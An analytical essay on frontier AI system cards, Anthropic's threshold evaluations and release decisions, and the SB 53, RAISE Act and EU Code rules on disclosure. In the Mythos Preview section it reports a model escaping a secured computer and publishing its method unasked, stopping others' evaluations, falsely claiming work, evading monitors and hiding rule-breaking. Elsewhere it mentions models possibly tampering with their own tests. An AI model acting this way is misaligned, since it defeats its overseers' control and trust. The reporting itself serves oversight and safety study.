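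Anthropic kept the conclusion and the reasoning together in its cards for Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It used ASL-3 safeguards for both. The open question was whether either model had crossed the next two thresholds in the RSP:

- CBRN-4, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state with a weapons programme, and
- AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

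Anthropic had mostly used rule-out tests for this. Such a test is saturated once models do well on it. It can then no longer rule anything out, and it may not distinguish one strong model from the next. The table gives some results from the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI research projects | A score below 0.6 rules out AI R&D-4 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
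| Speeding up low-level code for AI | 100 times faster | 252 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental set-up |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 16.5 times | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, harder cases | 90% correct | 69% | 66% |
| Six short computational biology tasks | Tasks on which the model passed the rule-out line | 3 | 6 |

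Opus 4.5 narrowly exceeded the first threshold, and Anthropic wrote that the model had "roughly reached" the thresholds for a straightforward rule-out. By February 2026, Anthropic considered most of the automated research tests useless for ruling anything out and expected to stop running them. It said much the same about biology.

The case for discarding these tests is slightly weaker than that suggests, because some results still give reasons to doubt that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job. Both models scored well below the threshold on the harder compiler cases, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor. It also fell short on the hardest forecasting task.

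The coding result in the second row is more worrying. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make that code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 exceeded that speedup only with an experimental scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Anthropic took the difference between scaffolds as a sign that existing tools were limiting the model. Similarly, o1 had looked weak in METR's tests until METR changed the set-up. If a better scaffold can more than double a score, a low score with the standard one is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

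Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The RSP had no threshold for hacking, so this result could not change the model's safety level. Anthropic said it would still invest in harder tests and closer monitoring.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic surveyed its own technical staff on whether the models could replace a researcher. There were good reasons to ask them. The tests used short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher works for weeks on vague ones, and people who do that work know what it involves. But the survey's design changed between the two models.

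| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 18 people, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16 people, with a deliberate effort to include general research and infrastructure staff |
| The question | Can it completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | Is it more than 50% likely that, with three months of better tools, it could replace an entry-level researcher? |
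| Line for ruling the threshold out | Under half answer yes, and the median productivity gain is below threefold | None set in advance |
| First answers | None said yes | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely, and 2 already possible |
| Result Anthropic used | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Median gain in their own productivity | 100% | 100% |

The first survey had a lenient written criterion, under which Anthropic could have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold even if eight of the 18 participants disagreed. None did, so the leniency made no difference. The participants had spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

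For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such line and said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of Anthropic's teams. Five of the 16 participants gave a positive answer. Anthropic noticed that several of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with help. It contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model could do the job.

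The clarifications may all have been genuine, and a badly worded question could easily produce answers like these. But Anthropic did not report going back to any of the 11 people who had answered "unlikely", some of whom might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds after discussing it. Checking only the positive answers can lower the count but not raise it. The participants also worked for Anthropic, which was about to release the model.

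In the section on the release decision, Anthropic reported the figure of zero but not the figure of five, although it mentioned that some participants thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools. The full count appears more than 170 pages later. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, because outsiders could not otherwise have questioned the result.

The survey's outcome had limited practical consequences. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risk from the model's possible misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic had not written a full case for Opus 4.5, but believed it could make one at least as strong as the sabotage report on Opus 4. It promised such reports for all later frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5, so that it could comply without deciding whether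 borderline models had crossed the threshold. The report for Opus 4.6 came out on February 10, a few days after the launch. More positive survey answers might have obliged Anthropic to finish it sooner.

In the first version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described this promise as covering "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5. On February 10 it changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining in the changelog that it wanted to match the original commitment. The new wording still left out the original's "clearly", a word that gives the company more room to decide that a model does not qualify.

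### The next biology threshold

The evidence on CBRN-4 came mainly from people working with the models. In a trial designed by Deloitte, scientists with PhD-level expertise wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered two results that would count as an important warning: a score more than twice that of the control group, which had only the internet, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so it came close to both thresholds but met neither.

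When it tested Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the new number better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. It did not mention the twofold threshold in reporting this trial. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, which was safe under either the old or the new threshold, so the change did not affect this model. Later models, however, can now improve much further before they trigger the warning.

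Those averages are hard to compare directly because participants had four days with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic acknowledged might explain some of the difference. Anthropic also revised the Opus 4.5 average from 5.8 critical failures in the earlier card to 5.6 in the later one, without explaining the change there.

In another trial, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. Those with Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as those without it. Anthropic had preregistered that the result would count as a warning only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work, so Anthropic concluded that the model still lacked the creativity needed for a new biological threat.

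In the release decision section of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic called its finding on CBRN-4 "less clear" than it would like. It said it had a limited understanding of the state programmes in question, partly because it could not access the relevant information. About 100 pages later, it judged that current models were "significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one seems to better describe a result of 1.97 against a line of 2. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote only that current models were "short of" the threshold.

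In May 2025, Anthropic had responded to similar doubts about Opus 4 by applying the stricter safeguards, but it did not do so here. By its own account it was still following the policy, because it had concluded that neither model crossed the threshold. A precautionary classification was also much easier to make in May, when the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, than it was here, when Anthropic still described its work on the threats at the next level as preliminary.

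### Mowshowitz's criticism and Anthropic's stated limits

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had been right to release the model under ASL-3 but objected to how it made the decision. Mowshowitz wrote that the process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for a future Opus 5. According to Mowshowitz, as models passed one test after another, Anthropic responded with surveys, and its leaders then went ahead "based on vibes".

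Mowshowitz's best point is about the 50% in the survey question. To rule out a threshold, a company needs to show that the model is very unlikely to have crossed it. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who thought it impossible. Sixteen answers of "unlikely" are therefore compatible with a substantial risk that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have largely avoided this problem by asking each person for a probability. Mowshowitz also asked how many positive answers would have changed the outcome, which can't be determined from the card because Anthropic set no cutoff in advance.

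Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, went further, calling the reliance on a survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. He thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. The 2023 policy did call for a pause in some cases, but it also allowed Anthropic to replace a test that proved too cautious. Barnett's complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of the survey chosen as the replacement, because it is hard for any model to fail a survey with no preset threshold.

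Anthropic conceded much of this before anyone criticized it. It described the autonomy finding as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone" where it could not tell how far the model was from the threshold. It considered it highly probable that models in the near future could cross that threshold. These grounds for release are unusually frank, which makes it harder to understand why Anthropic had no rule for what to do when a finding became too tenuous to use.

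Anthropic disclosed another problem under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, because it had found no evidence of such aims in the model and thought its training was unlikely to produce them. But it warned that hurried teams might come to accept code changes they did not fully understand.

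Outside testers also had little time. According to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, which was the clearest objection in the May 2025 card. When it tested Opus 4.6, it found that the model's output often mentioned being tested. Apollo said it needed more time for a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without that assessment.

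## 2025 to 2026: late cards, missing cards and the laws that require publication

Before January 2026, no American law required developers to publish system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish long ones for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Several times in 2025, however, a large developer published a model's card weeks after launch, and in one case OpenAI decided that a model did not need one.

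### Two promises without a deadline

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. Each report would cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". OpenAI used the same phrase in the GPT-4V card two months later.

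The companies set no deadline for publishing a report. They also limited the promise to models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, giving GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. That could mean every later model more powerful than GPT-4, or only a model more powerful than everything already on the market when it is released, and the difference became important in 2025.

The second promise came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts. Elon Musk's xAI, which was not in the White House group, signed this one. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive. Again they set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and no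 authority could penalize a company for breaking its promise.

### Four releases in 2025

| Model | Launch | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

Deep Research searches the web for several minutes and reports what it finds. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published the card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its preparedness tests and governance reviews before the first launch, so it had the main results for more than three weeks before publishing them. These included its first medium score for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework allowed release. The timing suggests that OpenAI thought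 the wider launch was the one that needed a card, although anyone could already sign up for the $200 plan. TechCrunch later cited the delay as one of several lapses in OpenAI's safety reporting.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Google's Gemini models, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback. Doshi said that Google had already done its safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a card of about six pages in April, two months before general availability. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

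The first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google later reported the model's results under that framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the model had reached none of the critical capability levels, but it had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with this release, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

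OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important.

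OpenAI's argument is fairly convincing for weapons and hacking, because a weaker model should rarely add a danger that a stronger one hasn't already. It is less convincing for behaviour. Owain Evans, a researcher who studies how training can make models misbehave, reported within days that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI did put some of GPT-4.1's scores on a safety results web page in May, but in the terms used for the invented model K, those scores are evidence without grounds.

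xAI gave no public reason for launching Grok 4 without a card. The timing was awkward, because a day earlier the Grok account on the social network X had posted messages praising Hitler. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor.

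xAI published the Grok 4 card on August 20. Its Risk Management Framework has the same date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The framework set a limit of 50% on how often a model may lie in a test of honesty under pressure, and the card reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4. The limit could constrain xAI only if the company set it before seeing the score. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, because both documents were dated the same day and the model had already been out for six weeks.

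### What a late card can and cannot do

A company can still explain its reasons for a release well three weeks afterward. The Deep Research card came out that late, but it includes the scores, the overall rating and the name of the body that gave the rating, much like the cards for GPT-4o and o1. The delay makes almost no difference to someone who reads the card a year later.

A late card does more harm to people who might have objected at the time. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's first weeks, a bank had to decide whether to build on it without knowing about the cyber alert. A biologist who thought OpenAI had misread a test could not point this out while Deep Research still had few users. The company also writes a late card knowing how the launch went. If nothing bad happened in the first three weeks, weak reasons for release look stronger, and readers can't easily tell which reasons the company had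 at release and which it found later.

A card published on launch day also comes after the release decision, so critics of late cards can overstate the difference. Under the 1978 environmental rules, US agencies circulated a draft impact statement and took comments before deciding. No developer has done this with any of the cards described so far. A launch-day card is still useful because outsiders can question the release from its first day, though not earlier.

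### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

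Those developers must publish two kinds of document. One is a safety framework, which they must also follow. The other is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. For every covered model it must give

- the release date, languages and types of output,
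- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and
- a website and a way for people to contact the developer.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework.

Developers must give California some information that they don't have to give the public. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone, within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according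 to an analysis for the California Legislature. Late amendments removed that provision and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement, described by a California State Assembly committee, for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

The public learns least about internal release decisions. In the Opus 4 card, for example, Anthropic did not respond to Apollo Research's advice against internal use. Under SB 53, the state might receive Anthropic's assessment of such a risk, but others would see it only if the company chose to publish it.

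The law mentions the decision to release a model in one place, where it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". This description covers the general procedure and is written once, then updated yearly. A developer does not have to record who reviewed the assessments for each model or what they concluded. It might have to summarize the review as one of the "other steps taken", but a sentence would probably be enough.

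SB 53 settles some of the arguments of 2025. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a launch limited to $200 subscribers would count. Google's case is less clear because the definition excludes access given primarily for "developing or evaluating" a model. Google could have argued that gathering feedback fell under this exclusion, but the argument would have been strained because it was also offering the model to paying customers. Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would have depended on how much computing was used to train it, which OpenAI does not publish. xAI would very likely have had to publish on July 9, since it advertised Grok 4 as the product of a cluster of 200,000 chips.

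Another provision lets developers remove trade secrets or dangerous details from their cards, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. A second prohibits developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making one about following their own framework. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

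The ban on false statements gives a card legal weight that the GPT-4 card never had. It may also tempt lawyers to make cards vaguer, because a statement like "our chief executive approved the launch because the score was below 20%" contains several claims that could be proved false, while "we assessed the risks and applied appropriate safeguards" contains hardly any. The required summaries limit how vague a card can be, but they have no minimum length or level of detail.

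Under SB 53, a developer can also change its own framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and published the change before the launch. A developer doing the same under SB 53 could wait until three weeks after the launch to publish. The justification requirement is still an improvement, because it records why the developer changed the rule.

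The bill relies on publicity to make companies careful. A California State Assembly analysis called it "a very light-touch approach". The light touch was intentional, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally went further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called this a better approach than California's law because it offered recourse against a company that failed to protect the public. A developer under that rule would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and would have been wise to keep a record of its reasoning.

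Amendments removed the rule before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

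New York's law differs from California's mostly in what developers must send to the regulator, which in New York is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes the shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days. Large developers also need the office's agreement to submit summaries of internal risk on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they need only tell the state.

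They must also file a disclosure statement every two years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three people whom officials can contact, but not the person who approves releases. Adding that person would have been easy and would have answered the second of the seven questions for every model.

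New York's office can write further rules, including new publication requirements. It could therefore ask for more than California does without a new law.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), completed that July, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers who don't sign it must do so by other means. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic backed the Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026, and developers have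 until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

Developers who sign the Code must decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. They may put the model on the market only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and then assess it again. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed release at any score up to medium, whereas the Code also requires the developer to argue that staying within its tiers makes the risk acceptable.

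Before placing a model on the market, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. One part, headed "Reasons for proceeding", is the closest thing to a decision record in any of the three texts. It must contain

- a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable",
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold", and
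- a description of "how the decision to proceed" was made, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it.

The rest of the report contains the evidence, including every test result relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. Requiring random samples is clever because it lets the AI Office see ordinary results, rather than cherry-picked examples like those OpenAI said it used in the GPT-4 card.

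| Question | EU Model Report, for the regulator | Transparency report in California and New York, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer decide? | The versions released and how their safeguards differ | Release date, intended uses and restrictions |
| Who decided? | How the decision was made, with no duty to give names | Nothing specific |
| Under which rule? | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Steps taken under the developer's own framework |
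| On what evidence? | All relevant results, with samples | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Against which alternatives? | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Over which objections? | How outside evaluators' input affected the decision, with their reports | How far outside evaluators took part |
| What would reopen the decision? | Conditions that would undermine the justification | Nothing, though a substantially modified model needs a new report |

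The developer must update the report if a condition described in the last answer in the European column comes about, or if a serious incident occurs. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months even if neither happens. Had these terms covered Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to describe what part Apollo's advice played in its decision and say in advance what would undermine its case for release.

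Unlike the 1978 environmental rules, none of the texts requires a developer to list the alternatives it considered, such as waiting or releasing to fewer people. They also don't require it to report dissent among its own staff. The Code encourages companies to let employees challenge decisions about risk, but the AI Office might never see a memorandum like Ellis Unger's on eteplirsen unless it asked about the "key decisions" that developers must keep track of.

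The greater limitation for most readers is that the Model Report is not public. The AI Office receives it without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the test results and the safeguards. It does not have to include the justification, the conditions or the account of the decision, so a developer can leave all of them out of its system card and still comply.

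The Code rightly requires a developer's reasons for proceeding before the evidence. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, about the length of Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it must first send an interim report that includes those reasons. The American laws allow no such delay, but they require only the evidence.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

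Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, released on December 19, 2025, covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by a model and loss of control. It describes how Anthropic judges model capabilities by tier, applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added harmful manipulation, so the framework covers all four risks that developers must always assess under the EU Code.

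Anthropic kept this framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company said the framework would serve for legal compliance, while the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of best practice that could go beyond the law or differ from it. The split is sensible because a company that faces fines for breaking its framework has an incentive to promise little in it, and a separate voluntary policy leaves room to promise more.

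It also makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce. California can penalize a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase means the compliance framework, breaking the RSP is not in itself a violation, although a misleading public statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still be one. Readers of a Claude card now have to check which of the two documents a given sentence refers to.

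Anthropic also keeps a short summary of each model on its website, with its release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, acceptable uses and main safety findings. For example, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "based on our assessments" it had deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as an earlier model. The format is close to California's list and shows how little the list requires. Such summaries can be accurate, readable and published on time but still leave out who approved the release.

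Anthropic publishes some of its reasoning about deployment in risk reports that are separate from its system cards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the contents of those reports seem broadly consistent with what developers must send to regulators in California and the EU. If so, Anthropic is voluntarily publishing much of what the law would let it disclose only to regulators.

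### Allegations and enforcement

In 2025, a company that failed to publish a system card was at worst breaking a promise. Since January 2026, failing to publish one can violate California law, but only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the law's main duties and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

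The best-known allegation so far concerns a developer's compliance with its own framework, not a missing card. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It maintained that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

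The dispute is about the third question, which rule applied and what it meant. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's reading because it had published both the framework and its classification of the model, but they could not settle the dispute because OpenAI had both written the ambiguous rule and interpreted it. No state appears to have fined a developer over a late, missing or inadequate card. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

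### Proposals in Congress

The state laws may not last in their present form. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* noted that the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state laws. Anthropic has also asked for a federal law. In 2025 it proposed requiring developers to provide system cards at deployment and update them when they substantially change a model, and making it illegal for developers to lie about following their own frameworks. By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own new proposal.

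Three bills were in play by early December 2026, none of them law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would add to the record of a release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would presumably still be explaining itself mainly by reference to its own rules.
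- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see objections that never reach a card.

Schiff's bill would change the most, because each approval would have a date and an official who gave it. The developer would also have to make its case before launch to someone who could refuse. The public might still learn little about that case, just as it learns little about a permit applicant's case from the Army Corps of Engineers' short permit notices.

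## April 2026: a card for a model withheld from general release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had given the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, but had decided against a general release. Anthropic stated this decision and its main reason, a "large increase in capabilities", in one sentence of the card's abstract.

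Like the company in the example of the invented model K, Anthropic published reassuring findings about Mythos Preview but still withheld it from general release. It concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remained low. It withheld the model mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, for which the policy has no threshold.

### From training to Project Glasswing

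The section "Release decision process", on pages 13 to 15, begins with a short history. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and staff got an early version on February 24. Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Defenders could use this skill to find and fix flaws, but attackers could use it too, so Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners.

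Anthropic calls this limited release Project Glasswing. Its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The project included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

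Anthropic relied on choosing users carefully instead of filtering their requests. It monitored the partners' use for signs of hacking misuse but did not block anything on those grounds, because legitimate defenders often need to do what an attacker would do. For a generally released model with similar skills, it planned to block clearly prohibited uses and most of the riskier uses that can serve both good and bad purposes. These two policies in the card explain much of the decision, because the safeguards that would have made a general release acceptable would also have hindered defenders.

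Anthropic did not explain in the release section how it had picked the partners. It said more in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, when it later extended the project to about 150 new organizations. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### The 24-hour review

Letting staff use a model is also a kind of release decision. Anthropic's staff use models in programming tools that run code, change files and start other programs, so a badly behaved model could damage the company's systems before any customer had access to it. Anthropic used to give staff access to a new snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready.

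Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of those tools for 24 hours. People from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. For example, they replayed a week of real staff requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They compiled the results into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

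The reviewers found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal the weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor detecting them, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done.

The worst behaviour appeared later, in a few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic observed, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites. When another researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations that other people were running. On rare occasions,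 early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave these versions to its staff. It also explained why the review had missed the problem:

- The checks included too few of the long working sessions in which the worst incidents occurred.
- Rare behaviour only shows up in a very large number of sessions.
- A small group of testers could not try as many kinds of work as the whole company would.
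- With only 24 hours, the reviewers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it for later models, with rehearsals beforehand. This is a good account of a decision that turned out to rest on weak evidence, and no law required Anthropic to publish it. But Anthropic called the review "successful" in the release section and didn't explain what the review had missed until nearly 50 pages later.

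In the same part of the card, Anthropic gave a reason for the limited release that the GPT-4 card lacked. It judged that the model's potential, especially for defending software, justified what it called the "seemingly-manageable" risks from the model's behaviour. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

### The third version of the policy

The third version of the RSP took effect on February 24, the day staff got the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision, was in force when the card came out. It has four thresholds:

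- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons,
- significantly helping expert-backed teams to make new ones, with effects far beyond those of COVID-19,
- having the access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and
- automating research, which means replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress.

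Under the second version, Anthropic had to determine which AI Safety Level each model needed. It must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but now uses safety levels only to describe the safeguards it already has. The policy now emphasizes an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months in a report covering all its released models. When it publicly deploys a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model changes the latest assessment. The card includes this explanation for Mythos Preview.

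Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but had not lowered any existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

The change makes the record broader but harder to check. In May 2025, the reasoning was short and easy to follow. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so the policy required ASL-3 safeguards. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but that its safeguards kept the risk "very low but not negligible". That conclusion is closer to what the public wants to know, but to test it, a reader has to weigh the whole argument, part of which is in the risk report.

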